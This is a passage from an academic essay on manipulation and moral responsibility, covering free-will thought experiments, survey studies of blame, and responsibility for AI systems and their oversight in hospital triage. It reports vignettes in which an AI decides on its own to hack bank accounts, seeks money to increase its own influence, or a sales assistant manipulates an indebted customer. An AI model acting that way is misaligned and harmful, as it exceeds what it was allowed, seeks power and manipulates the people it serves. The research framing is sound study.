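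This suggests the other difference, that another agent controls the victim. De Marco and Cyr discuss a version by Gideon Yaffe, who compares two people growing up in isolation. A monarch confines one to make him docile, while the other is isolated by bad luck. If the unlucky one begins to think for himself, he may turn out differently. If the prisoner did, the monarch would intervene to keep him docile. Yaffe concludes that a manipulator leaves his victim with fewer possible lives than natural causes would.

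De Marco and Cyr find several problems with this kind of view. If Sally's manipulators died right after changing her values, they couldn't correct her, but she would be no more responsible. A person may also be responsible despite having a controller in the background. In a typical "Frankfurt case", named after an example Frankfurt gave in 1969, a neuroscientist secretly monitors a man's brain and will intervene if the man is about to make a choice the neuroscientist doesn't want. The man makes the desired choice on his own, so the neuroscientist does nothing, and many philosophers think the man is responsible even though he couldn't have chosen otherwise. Finally, a view that depends on a manipulator can't excuse Natalie, though its supporters are often happy to hold her responsible.

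The two proposals give different results for these characters:

| Agent | Did something bypass her or his judgement? | Did another agent plan the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Sally | Yes | Yes |
| Natalie | Yes | No |
| Ernie | No | Yes |
| Ordinary person in a deterministic world | No | No |

Incompatibilists can point out that none of the four agents has ultimate control over the causes of what they do. This lack of control would by itself explain why the first three seem not to be responsible. A soft-liner who excuses all three needs either two explanations or a reason to reconsider one of the cases.

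Xiaofei Liu reconsiders the cases without a manipulator. He imagines a Plum whose character comes from radio signals sent at random by a machine that nobody designed or controls. In Liu's view, this Plum is no different from anyone else in a deterministic world and is therefore responsible for killing White. Liu argues that bypassing theorists face a dilemma. If they excuse Plum, they must excuse everyone in a deterministic world and give up compatibilism. If they hold him responsible, they have taken the hard line after all.

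De Marco replies that we first need to know what the signals did. If they suddenly overturned values that Plum had held for years, he meets Mele's conditions, and a compatibilist can excuse him without excusing people who have never undergone anything similar. If they only gave him an occasional urge that he could resist, he is more like Carl, and it is easier to accept holding him responsible.

### Why people excuse Bill

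Philosophers on both sides mostly agree that manipulated agents seem unfree, but disagree about why. Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, doubts that they can settle this by reflection. Readers fill in the stories differently, and psychologists have found that people are bad at identifying which feature of a situation caused their reaction.

Sripada asked 240 people to read about Bill, who hates Mrs White. He thinks calmly about what to do, kills her, and wholeheartedly endorses the killing afterwards. Half the participants then learned that Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination, had taken Bill from an orphanage as an infant and secretly raised him to want Mrs White dead. The other half learned that Dr Z had planned this, but that another family adopted Bill first and he came to hate Mrs White by chance. In the first group, 36% agreed that Bill killed Mrs White of his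 own free will, compared with 91% in the second.

Participants also answered questions about two kinds of damage that manipulation might do. Sripada calls one corrupted information, such as false beliefs about Mrs White or ignorance of non-violent alternatives. The other is deep-self discordance, a conflict between the killing and the kind of person Bill really is. Compatibilists can excuse Bill on either ground, and determinism implies neither kind of damage.

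Sripada then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of manipulation's effect on free-will ratings ran through these beliefs. With one such belief, the calculation is:

total effect = direct effect + (*a* × *b*)

Here *a* is how much the manipulation story strengthens the belief, and *b* is how much free-will ratings change with each extra point of belief among people who read the same story. In Sripada's full model, which included both kinds of damage, the two together accounted for 82% of the story's effect on free-will ratings, and the remaining direct effect was not significant. He concluded that people excuse Bill because they think Dr Z damaged his mind, not because Bill lacks ultimate control.

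In a second study, 120 people read the manipulation story with an added paragraph saying that Bill had learned right from wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White and had values that permitted killing her. They rated his free will higher, as Sripada predicted. But Björnsson notes that the ratings were still closer to those for the original manipulated Bill than to those for the Bill whom Dr Z never manipulated.

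Björnsson also objects to the wording of Sripada's questions. One statement about Bill's deep self was that he "killed only because Dr. Z wanted him to". Participants might agree simply because they saw Dr Z as the ultimate cause of the killing, which is what incompatibilists think excuses Bill. Björnsson reran the study without such phrases and replaced a question about control with one about whether Bill deserved punishment. He recruited 361 people and analysed the answers of the 301 who correctly answered two questions about the story.

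This time the direct effect was highly significant and made up 43% of the total, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 56%. The combined rating for free will, responsibility and desert fell by 1.5 points, from 6.6 out of 7 without manipulation to 5.1 with it, and about 0.65 points of that drop was not mediated by either kind of damage. Björnsson then compared causal models of the answers. Based on the models that fitted best, people's views about Bill's real self seem to follow partly from their views about his responsibility and about what ultimately explains the killing. In these models, people don't first decide that the killing was out of character and then excuse him for that reason.

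In his later handbook chapter, Björnsson lists Sripada's explanation as "debunked". That seems too strong. In the mediation analysis, the two kinds of damage accounted for more than half of the effect. The direct effect is the part that the measured beliefs don't explain, and it could come from something else that compatibilists care about. The obvious candidate is Dr Z's plan, since someone who thinks another agent's control matters would expect the plan to have an effect of its own. Björnsson acknowledges this gap, since he infers incompatibilist tendencies only if there are no plausible compatibilist explanations besides corrupted information and deep-self discordance.

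The causal models are also less decisive than they look, because they rest on correlations between answers that the same people gave at about the same time. When Björnsson searched for models of Sripada's data, those in which judgements about Bill's real self come first did better than those with the reverse order, as Sripada would expect. But models with a direct effect of manipulation did much better than models without one, which counts against Sripada's main claim.

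Another objection, which Gorin raises in *What Makes an Intuition a Compatibilist Intuition?* (2013), is that many participants did not think Bill met all the usual compatibilist conditions. On average, 63% of those who read about the manipulation agreed with the statements about corrupted information. Pereboom's Plum is supposed to meet the compatibilist conditions, so these participants were judging a different kind of manipulation victim.

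### Which part of manipulation matters

Dr Z both planned the murder and shaped Bill's mind, so the studies of Bill can't show which of these matters more. Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's four cases in 2013 and found that ratings of free will, responsibility and blame differed significantly across all four. He also found that a brain tumour reduced an agent's responsibility much less than an intentional manipulator did. When he controlled for the manipulator's intention, participants tended to hold the agents responsible, which he suggested might justify the hard-line reply.

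The most systematic study is Murray and Lombrozo's *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (2017). They ran seven experiments with 480 participants each, using six stories in which a chain of events ends in a death. They excluded about a quarter of the people they recruited, mostly or partly for failing simple questions about the story. In one story, a tourist at the top of a Manhattan skyscraper wants to kill Cedric, who is having breakfast at an outdoor table, and drops a pill into a cup of coffee below. The drug makes a businessman at the table desperately want to kill someone, so he jumps up and knocks the table over, and Cedric hits his head and dies. In another version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman chooses to kill Cedric rather than be scalded.

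Participants rated whether the businessman was morally responsible, exercised free will, deserved blame and caused the death, and Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings. The average was 5.74 out of 7 with the pigeon and 3.52 with the tourist. This replicates the earlier finding that manipulation lowers responsibility. The other six experiments added one feature at a time to the person or thing that starts the chain:

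| Feature added at the start of the chain | Second person's rating without it | Second person's rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Being human, while acting by accident | 2.77 | 2.75 |
| Acting on purpose | 3.96 | 3.63 |
| Foreseeing what the second person will do | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| Intending the second person's action | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Intending the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Bypassing the second person's reasoning | 5.42 | 3.63 |

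We can compare ratings within a row but not across all the rows, because the second person intends to kill only in the last three. The first three features did not significantly affect ratings of his responsibility, but the last three did. Bypassing had by far the largest effect and was the only added feature that brought the rating of someone who meant to kill below the midpoint of 4.

Murray and Lombrozo also tested whether these effects had anything to do with manipulation. People might hold the businessman less responsible simply because someone else shares his aim. If so, his intentions should also lower the tourist's responsibility rating, even though he acts later and can't have influenced the tourist. That happened in several experiments. The tourist's effect on the businessman's rating was significantly larger than the businessman's effect on the tourist's only in the two experiments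 that involved bypassing, so the smaller effects of the tourist's intentions may have little to do with control.

### What the results mean for each premise

Murray and Lombrozo conclude from this that, judging by ordinary intuitions, no kind of manipulation makes both premises true. If the manipulation in the first premise doesn't involve bypassing, people still hold the victim responsible, so the first premise is false. If it does involve bypassing, the victim differs from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, so the second premise is false.

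People clearly share the intuition that manipulation *reduces* responsibility, but they agree much less that it removes responsibility altogether, as the first premise asserts. Participants gave Björnsson's manipulated Bill an average rating of 5.1. Even the businessman whose judgement the tourist bypassed averaged 3.58 for moral responsibility alone, with a standard deviation of 1.89, so many participants must have agreed that he was responsible. An incompatibilist could weaken the premise to match the data, but the argument would then show only that determinism reduces responsibility.

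The businessman is also a poor stand-in for Plum. He "desperately" wants to kill, so participants may have assumed that he couldn't resist, whereas Pereboom stipulates that Plum's desire is resistible. Compatibilists would excuse a man who couldn't resist his desire, regardless of how he acquired it.

The evidence on the second premise is weaker still, since the stories about Bill and the businessman don't specify that the world is deterministic. When Dr Z's plan fell through, participants mostly rejected the statement that factors outside Bill's control ultimately explained the killing, rating it 2.1 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.9 when Dr Z succeeded. They were comparing a manipulated man with an ordinary one, whereas the second premise compares him with a man whose every decision has causes that go back to before his birth. Feltz included Pereboom's deterministic case, and his participants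 judged it differently from the other three. That suggests people see some difference between manipulation and determinism, but it doesn't show what the difference is.

A better test would make every story explicitly deterministic and independently vary the two proposed differences, which are whether something bypasses the agent's judgement and whether anybody planned what the agent does. That would produce versions of Sally, Natalie, Ernie and an ordinary person. Murray and Lombrozo had no version of Natalie, because in all their stories with bypassing, somebody intends what the agent does.

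Even a perfect experiment would leave the second premise partly open, because the premise is about which differences matter. Suppose the experiment confirms that people excuse an agent more readily when a neuroscientist changed her desires than when a tumour did. Someone who thinks it matters whether another agent controlled her would take this as support. A critic could reply that she had equal control over her actions in both cases, and that people are letting their anger at the neuroscientist affect their view of his victim. The same result would then help to debunk the intuition.

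Bypassing needs a moral argument too, but one is easier to find. It is reasonable to hold people accountable for values they had a chance to examine, and Sally had no such chance. But Murray and Lombrozo suggest a different explanation for their results, which is that people judge how securely an outcome depends on each agent across different possible circumstances. Someone who intends a death will usually find another way if the first one fails, so the death depends more securely on him and less securely on anyone he uses. Yet the neuroscientist in a Frankfurt case also makes the outcome secure, and many philosophers think the man he monitors is responsible. If people are responding to this kind of security, philosophers may doubt that it ought to count.

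### Using the same data for different purposes

Nearly two thirds of Sripada's participants did not agree that the manipulated Bill acted of his own free will, which seems to favour the first premise. But their average answer was on the side of agreement that Bill was morally responsible. If people are reliable on both questions, Bill was responsible without being free, which conflicts with the view of most philosophers in this debate that responsibility requires freedom. Anyone who wants to use these answers as evidence first has to find out whether participants meant by "free will" what philosophers mean by it.

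Critics of surveys can reply that hardly anyone in these studies judged the intended case. Kauppinen would want to ask participants why they thought Bill was misinformed, and whether they would still excuse him if he wasn't. Sripada's extra paragraph was a crude substitute for this conversation, and it changed people's ratings. But the critics still need somebody's intuition to support the first premise, and Björnsson suspects that philosophers' intuitions may follow their theories. Compatibilists may attend to whatever makes Plum look responsible, and incompatibilists to whatever makes him look like a victim. The intuitions of people with no theory to defend can serve as a check on both groups.

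A follower of Strawson would ask why people withdraw blame when they do. If we excuse the businessman because the killing reveals the drug's effect and not his own attitude to Cedric, determinism provides no such excuse, since a murderer in a deterministic world may still feel real contempt for his victim. A revisionist such as Vargas could even accept Björnsson's evidence that ordinary people have incompatibilist tendencies, and treat those tendencies as a part of common sense that people should give up.

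A lawyer doesn't need to know whether either premise is true to predict how a jury will treat a manipulated defendant. The law already allows lighter punishment in cases of entrapment. Murray and Lombrozo's results suggest that jurors would show much more sympathy to a defendant whose drink was drugged than to one who was merely steered into a tempting situation. When the tourist only arranged the circumstances, participants still rated a businessman who meant to kill at 4.87 or higher. Most real manipulation is this milder kind, so surveys about mind-altering pills and implanted desires may greatly overstate how far people will excuse its victims.

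## Responsibility when people, AI systems and developers direct one another

In the stories about Plum, Sally and Bill, people control other people. Writers who connect manipulation with AI may have any of three relationships in mind: a developer builds an AI system and chooses its goals, a user tells a system to do something harmful, or a system changes what a person believes or wants and the person then does harm. The AI is in Plum's position in the first two cases and in the neuroscientists' position in the third.

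All of this can happen in one incident. Suppose a bank trains a sales assistant to close deals, a manager tells it to concentrate on people in debt, and the assistant persuades one of them to take out a loan in his brother's name. We might ask whether its training or the manager's order excuses the assistant, and whether what the assistant told the customer excuses him. Evidence about manipulated humans may help answer one of these questions and be irrelevant to another.

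### Developers and the systems they design

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that a designed machine has the same excuse as a covertly manipulated person. He starts with companies, which people commonly hold responsible for acts such as dumping waste in a river. He thinks a company can be responsible because it controls what it does, aims at doing it and knows that it causes harm. An intelligent machine seems to meet these conditions too, because it can rank its options, represent the world and its goals, and contain some definition of harm.

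He then argues that the machine lacks control after all. Suppose X allows Y to do only things that harm Z. Y may still be responsible for what he does, because he may want to harm Z anyway. But if X secretly alters Y's mind so that Y can't conceive of doing anything else, Y is not responsible. Robert Kane calls this "covert nonconstraining control", in which the victim does what he wants but somebody else has arranged what he wants. Courtenage's argument is roughly this:

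1. A person is not responsible for a choice if someone else covertly gave him the beliefs and desires behind it.
2. Designers give a machine the beliefs and desires behind its choices, and the machine is unaware of this.
3. So the machine is not responsible for its choices.

Companies also have designs, in their charters and policies, but Courtenage thinks they can escape those designs because they are made up of people. A board can change a company's policy on pollution because its members care about rivers, whatever the founders wanted. A machine's users can also change it, but they are not part of it as members are part of a company. Adding randomness doesn't free the machine from its design either, since the designers chose to add it. If the machine rewrites its own code, it still evaluates the changes by the standards it started with.

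Courtenage allows one possible exception. If designers told a robot only to make humans happy by being happy itself, and left it to learn how, their influence might be too weak to excuse the robot. He does not say how weak it would have to be.

The comparison with a manipulated person matters only if the machine could otherwise have been responsible. A thermostat that turns off the heating in a care home isn't responsible, whether or not its designers manipulated it. In Strawson's terms, the thermostat is exempt, so the question of an excuse doesn't arise. Someone who thinks that blame requires moral understanding will say the same about today's AI systems and reach Courtenage's conclusion without mentioning design. His argument is therefore best read as a reply to people who think that machines can be responsible, such as the philosopher Christian List.

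Courtenage argues that a machine needn't be conscious to be a candidate for responsibility, because companies aren't conscious and we blame them. But he allows that companies get free will from their members, and a critic can say that they get consciousness in the same way. He cites the philosopher Stephanie Collins, who holds a view like this. So the example of companies doesn't show that something with no conscious members could be responsible.

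Even if a machine could be responsible, it isn't clear which manipulated human it resembles. The psychologists replaced values that Sally already had, whereas a new machine has no earlier values to replace. This makes it hard to apply Murray and Lombrozo's finding that bypassing reduces responsibility most, because their businessman could reason for himself before he drank the coffee. Bill, whom Dr Z indoctrinated from infancy, is a closer match. Björnsson's participants held Bill less responsible because of the indoctrination, but their average rating stayed above the midpoint. If people judged machines in the same way, design would reduce their responsibility without removing it. Courtenage's argument doesn't allow for such a partial reduction, because he holds that manipulation excuses only when it is total.

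Dr Z also got the murder he wanted, whereas a developer whose system robs a bank usually didn't want a robbery. Courtenage can reply that the system's goals still came from its design, even if its actions surprised everyone. But parents and teachers also give children many of their goals, and he accepts that people can be free enough to be responsible despite such influences. So he needs to show that designers determine much more than parents do. That is plausible for a facial recognition program with a fixed list of categories, but less obvious for a system that learned most of what it does from text its developers never read.

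The argument is also in tension with the responsibility gap. Matthias thinks developers have too little control over learning machines to deserve blame, while Courtenage thinks they have so much that the machines don't deserve it. Both could be right, since Matthias is discussing what a machine does and Courtenage is discussing where its goals come from. But the machine's excuse is strongest when a developer deliberately builds in a harmful aim, and the developer is then the obvious person to blame. When a harmful aim arises by accident, the machine seems less controlled by its developer, who may be blameless too. Courtenage leaves open who is responsible if the machine isn't.

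### Users who tell an AI system what to do

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments about a bank robbery. British and American participants recruited online used separate scales from 0 to 100 to rate how far each party caused the loss, deserved blame for it and could have foreseen it.

In the first experiment, 50 people read that Henry Brown asked a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly" and that the AI decided by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and Henry's at 45. They also rated the AI higher for causing the loss (80 against 42) and for being able to foresee it (68 against 38). When they explained their ratings, they mentioned intent or foreseeability most often (26% of responses), followed by autonomy (20%) and broken norms (18%).

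The second experiment had three versions, with just over 50 people in each. In the first, Henry ordered the hacking. In the second, he asked only for money. In the third, he merely told the AI that he hoped to fund a political campaign, and the AI concluded that money would increase its own influence and tried to get it. A third experiment, with about 80 people per version, swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and Henry hacked the bank without help.

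| What happened | Average blame for the AI | Average blame for Henry |
|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the AI to hack the bank | 47 | 87 |
| Henry asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 74 | 50 |
| Henry mentions his campaign and the AI decides to seek money | 73 | 49 |
| The AI orders Henry to hack the bank | 57 | 87 |
| The AI asks for money and Henry decides to hack | 26 | 94 |

When Henry ordered the crime, participants blamed him much more than the AI, even though the AI carried it out. His blame rose from 50 to 87 when he gave the order, but the increase is hard to interpret precisely because the story calls him "malicious" only in that version. It made no significant difference whether the AI chose only the means or the goal as well.

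Henry's average rating of 49 in the campaign version is odd, since he only talked about his plans. The standard deviation was 35, so participants disagreed widely. Some may have thought he was partly to blame for giving a powerful system ideas, and others may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure.

Swapping the roles gives more direct evidence about manipulation. Participants blamed the AI about 26 points less for the hacking when it was explicitly ordered to hack than when it chose the means itself. When Henry did the hacking, an explicit order reduced his blame by only about 7 points. People seem to treat an order as a much better excuse for an AI than for a person, perhaps because they think a person can refuse. Carro and Lagnado favour an explanation of this kind, though they did not measure how much control participants thought each party had.

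Another possibility is that an order from an AI counts for less than an order from a human. The experiments can't rule this out because in none of them does a human give an order to another human. An earlier study by Cheung and colleagues, which Carro and Lagnado cite, did use two humans, and its participants generally saw the one who carried out the act as the main cause. That makes it more likely that participants' judgments depend on whether a human or an AI carries out the order.

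Henry tells the AI openly what he wants and neither deceives nor reprograms it, so he isn't manipulating it in the philosophers' sense. The results therefore can't show whether people would excuse a manipulated AI, although they do suggest that findings about directed humans don't automatically apply to machines. In a better test, Henry could lie to the AI, telling it that the bank had hired him to check its security and that the money would go straight back. If participants think an AI can be deceived, they should blame it less than when it knows it is stealing. If they blame it equally in both cases, they probably never considered its knowledge a condition of its guilt.

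### Adding a developer, or dividing the AI

In the fourth experiment, participants also judged the company that had developed the AI. In the version where Henry ordered the hacking, the developer's tests had shown that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants rated Henry's blame at 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI's at 49. In the version where Henry asked only for money, the developer had not tested the system properly, and Henry went grocery shopping while the AI worked. Participants blamed the developer most, at 82, followed by the AI at 68 and Henry at 36.

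Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding the developer made people see Henry as less of a cause but left their view of the AI unchanged. They base this on a comparison with the second experiment, which had no developer. When Henry asked only for money, his causal rating was 51 in that experiment and 38 with the developer present (*p* = 0.040). The AI's rating also fell, from 80 to 73, but not significantly. A direct test found no significant difference between the two falls, so the data don't establish that the developer affected one party more than the other. In the version where Henry orders the hacking, the developer had no significant effect on his causal rating.

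The comparison has another weakness, because the second experiment included a paragraph about Henry's political campaign and the fourth did not. The first experiment also left it out, and Henry's causal rating there was already 42. In the fourth experiment, which added the developer, his rating was only 4 points lower than in the first, and the AI's was 7 points lower. This comparison is imperfect too, because only the fourth experiment included the detail that Henry left the AI unsupervised. But it suggests that the missing paragraph, rather than the developer, may explain much of the fall.

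The experiment is also a poor test of Courtenage's argument, because the developer in it is careless and does not control the AI. Researchers could instead compare a developer who secretly trains an AI to steal with one whose AI learns to steal by accident. If people think design excuses an AI, they should blame it less when its developer wanted it to steal.

The fifth experiment divided the AI into a language model, which worked out the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. When Henry asked only for money and the system chose to steal it, participants blamed the tool more than the model (79 against 70) and gave Henry 28. When he ordered the hacking, they blamed the two components about equally, at 50 and 48, and gave Henry 93.

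Carro and Lagnado also report that dividing the AI into two components made it seem less of a cause, with its rating falling from 79.5 to 68.7. They say the second figure is the average of the two components' ratings, but it is the language model's rating alone. The average is 73.5, which makes the fall about half as large.

Carro and Lagnado found that people still held humans responsible for what an autonomous AI did, which they say runs counter to the responsibility gap. But Matthias and Sparrow were writing about who deserves blame rather than whom people would blame.

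### Whether technology can manipulate people

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system's influence on a person can count as manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) explain in *Online manipulation* that most accounts require a manipulator with intentions. Marcia Baron supports this requirement by pointing out that it would be strange to say "I didn't mean to" when apologising for manipulating someone. If she is right, a video site's recommendation software can't manipulate anyone, though the people who run the site can use it to manipulate users.

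Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, proposes a test for manipulation that doesn't depend on intentions. On his view, an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and its form isn't explained by the aim of showing people reasons. Suppose a shop lets software try several versions of its website and keep whichever sells the most. The winning version may wear customers down until they give up trying to cancel a subscription. Nobody set out to trick them, but nobody cared whether the design gave them good reasons to stay. Klenk thinks we can apply the test to the software itself by asking what its features are for. A "watch next" button is manipulative if its function is to keep people watching rather than to help them decide what is worth watching.

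Klenk's earlier chapter, *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, starts from the victim instead. Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Klenk argues that if Iago turned out to be a robot without intentions, the way Othello came to believe this would be just as wrong. He concludes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" excludes cases like that of a kidnapped woman who learns to love the piano because there is nothing else in the cellar. An injustice led to her love of the piano, but she might have come to love it in similar circumstances without one, so Klenk doesn't count it as manipulated.

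This account seems too broad. A man who hands his wallet to a robber does so only because of an injustice, but the robber has coerced him, not manipulated him. It is also hard to find a case of manipulation without injustice. If someone suggests that flirting can be one, Klenk replies that it must then involve a small injustice.

Whether we call the influence manipulation may not matter much for responsibility, though. Iago manipulates Othello, yet most people would still blame Othello for the killing. Jongepier and Klenk note that the cases in the free will debate are much cruder than everyday manipulation, and they cite a view on which manipulated people keep all the control that responsibility requires. If Othello has any excuse, it is that he believed a lie and could not easily discover the truth, and he would have the same excuse if an AI system had told him the lie.

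Those who think a person is excused because her judgement was bypassed can likewise excuse Natalie, even though the storm that changed her had no intentions. Only people who think the manipulator's plan matters need to know whether an AI can have a plan. Even they could look instead to the company behind the AI, if that company planned what its users would do.

### Whether lay people can recognise manipulation

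Philosophers' disagreement about manipulation also raises a doubt about surveys. Jongepier and Klenk say it isn't clear how much we can learn about manipulation from lay people's intuitions, especially if manipulation is a technical concept that takes expertise to grasp. In an experiment that was unpublished when Klenk described it, Klenk, Liu and Hancock gave participants short versions of typical cases of manipulation, including Othello's. Participants agreed that the cases were manipulation but disagreed about which feature mattered: that the victim was deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced.

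Klenk uses this result to support his own account. He argues that people evolved to notice when others cheat them, so they are probably not badly mistaken about what manipulation is. If they are all responding to injustice, their different answers no longer imply widespread error. However, injustice was not among the four options, so the experiment gives no direct evidence that anyone was responding to it. People can also recognise something reliably without being able to say what makes it so, just as most English speakers can hear that "a red big car" sounds wrong though few could state the rule.

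Researchers studying responsibility can largely avoid this problem by not using the word "manipulation". They can describe what an AI did to someone and ask how much blame the person deserves for what she did next, which participants can answer without a theory of manipulation.

### An experiment on people deceived by AI

None of the experiments on manipulation and blame described so far tested this with deception by an AI. Dr Z and the tourist with the pill are both human. Teng and colleagues' chatbot changed people's moral judgements, but nobody rated how responsible those people would be for acting on them. The nearest result is the blame rating of 87 that participants gave Henry when an AI ordered him to hack the bank, but Henry knew he was stealing.

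The triage case could fill the gap. Suppose the nurse sends the man with back pain home because she believes that a doctor has already examined him. No doctor has, and he dies. Each participant would read one of three explanations of her mistake:

- A clerk accidentally put another patient's notes in the man's file.
- A colleague lied to her because he wanted a shorter queue.
- The hospital's AI assistant told her so. Its developer had trained it to shorten queues, but nobody had intended it to give false information.

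The clerk's version is essential because a false belief can excuse someone regardless of how she acquired it. If participants blame the nurse equally in all three versions, they probably excuse her because of her ignorance, and the deception has no additional effect. If they blame her less after the colleague's lie than after the clerk's mistake, the deception itself reduces blame. The AI version would then show whether people treat a machine's false statement more like a lie or more like a mistake.

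Participants might also blame the nurse *more* when the falsehood came from the AI, because they think she should have known better than to trust it. This is quite likely given the team studies, in which people held a human more responsible when the other team member was an AI. To test this, researchers could also vary whether the nurse could have checked the man's record in a minute or had no access to it. If participants are blaming her for careless trust, the extra blame should mostly disappear when she had no way to check.

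That makes six versions. Researchers would need about 175 people per version, or roughly 1,050 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference between two versions (*d* = 0.3). With 80 per version, as in most of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, they could expect to detect only differences of about 0.44 or more. Participants should also answer yes or no to whether the nurse deserves any blame, and then say whether they think the assistant knew its statement was false.

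The nurse's values stay the same, so researchers would learn little from this experiment about people whom an AI has changed more deeply. To study such people, they could use a story about a gentle man who comes to despise his neighbours after months of talking to a chatbot and then attacks one of them. They could compare him with a man whose friend talked him into the same contempt, and with another whose contempt came from a brain tumour. If participants excuse the chatbot's user about as little as the man persuaded by his friend, they probably think he could have questioned what the chatbot told him. If they excuse him as readily as the man with the tumour, they probably see the chatbot's influence as something that happened to him.

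## What survey evidence can contribute to decisions about AI oversight

A hospital about to introduce a triage tool can't wait for researchers to run these experiments. Its managers have to decide now who may overrule the tool's ratings, who may switch it off, what staff and patients will know about it, who will answer to the family if a patient dies, and who will pay. Surveys bear on each decision differently.

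### The parts of an oversight decision

The number of the tool's mistakes that a nurse will catch depends on the nurse, the tool and how busy the waiting room is. Survey respondents know little about any of these, so their judgements about blame are irrelevant to whether she should approve every rating. Their attitudes can still limit what the hospital does, because a tool is useless if patients refuse to let it assess them. Patients also have a fair claim to be heard on the trade-off between waiting times and mistakes.

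What staff need to know must also be established mostly by testing. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites research in which people relied too much on algorithmic advice, or became complacent, even though they kept formal authority over the decision. Telling the nurse that she has the final say is therefore not enough, and only trials with nurses can establish what else would help her. But the paper also criticises research on oversight for concentrating on the person using the system and neglecting the people it affects. Lay judgements are more useful for questions about what those people are owed. If most people think on reflection that a patient should know that software put him at the back of the queue, that is some evidence that the hospital owes him this information. People need no technical knowledge to make that judgement.

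Lay judgements carry the most evidential weight on the question of who should answer for a failure, because respondents have a lifetime of practice at demanding and giving explanations. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defends "strict moral answerability", the view that someone who sets an AI agent to work owes an explanation for the harm it does even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions beforehand. Researchers could ask people whether they agree, for example in a case where a hospital's AI agent harms a patient. The answers would be evidence about what the hospital owes the patient's family, as well as a prediction of what the family will expect.

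Lawmakers can make a manufacturer pay compensation without deciding that it deserves blame, so they can't infer from ratings of blame whether it should pay. Answers to survey questions directly about compensation are more relevant, but they express a policy preference, which lawmakers have to weigh against other considerations, such as who can most easily insure against the loss.

### Meaningful human control

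Engineers and lawyers often classify oversight by the overseer's place in the "loop". A nurse using an AI tool is in the loop if the tool can't act without her approval, on the loop if she monitors it and may intervene, and out of the loop if she has no role once it is running. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that this classification leaves out too much. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has very little control.

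Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for "meaningful human control", a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. Both conditions come from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's compatibilist theory, under which a person is responsible for an action only if it results from a process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory to machines by treating an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act.

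The *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant human reasons and with the facts that matter to those reasons. A program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs failed this condition. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves in its training pictures were standing in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A triage tool might similarly learn to classify patients who arrive by ambulance as urgent. It would usually be right, but it would misjudge a man who walked in with a torn artery.

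On this account, the reasons that guide a system needn't be good ones. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, because it does what he wants. A hospital board that cared only about short queues could have meaningful control over a dangerous triage tool. Control makes it possible to hold someone responsible for a system without making the system acceptable, and somebody still has to decide which reasons should guide the tool.

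The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and its likely effects. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose the hospital's IT staff know the tool often misjudges back pain but assume the nurses will catch its mistakes. The nurses know they answer for their patients but overestimate the tool's reliability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers and military commanders in the same position, and conclude that there is a responsibility gap. The hospital could close its gap by training the nurses properly, or by making clear to the IT staff that they too will answer for the tool's mistakes.

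### The triage experiments

*In the loop, out of sync* reports two experiments, with 780 participants in total, on whether lay judgements follow either of these ways of thinking about control. It is an anonymised conference abstract that gives few figures, and no full paper seems to have appeared yet. In *Autonomous Systems, Moral Responsibility and Control Architectures*, Bauer (2026) announced a talk in March by Markus Kneer with new data on the same control structures. These data may come from the same project.

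In every version of the story, a triage tool wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. Participants rated how responsible the tool, the nurse who operates it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it were.

The first experiment had 260 participants and varied only whether the nurse was in, on or out of the loop. Ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board were very similar whether she was in or on the loop, but differed significantly when she was out of it, by more than 1.39 standard deviations for the nurse and more than 0.73 for the others. The direction of the difference is missing from the text, but presumably participants held the nurse less responsible when she had no role. Ratings of the tool were effectively the same in all three versions.

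The researchers conclude that lay people are largely insensitive to the distinction between in-the-loop and on-the-loop control, although lawyers and regulators emphasize it heavily. But with about 87 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Participants may also have had a good reason to treat the two arrangements alike, because the nurse could have stopped the mistake in both. She could not have stopped it when she was out of the loop, and this is the difference that matters under the control principle.

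In the second experiment, 520 participants each read about one of the same three arrangements, in which the system either met or violated the tracking and tracing conditions. Violations led participants to blame the IT staff and the board more but had practically no effect on ratings of the nurse or the tool.

The effects on the IT staff and the board are fairly small, although the researchers call them pronounced. They account for 2.1% and 3.4% of the variation in ratings (partial eta squared), which corresponds to *d* values of roughly 0.3 and 0.4. When the design was at fault, participants blamed the nurse's superiors more but didn't blame her any less, so the researchers' claim that design failures "shift" blame up the chain of decisions is also misleading. If families react in the same way, a nurse can't expect them to excuse her because somebody else designed the tool badly.

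### Feeling responsible and being held responsible

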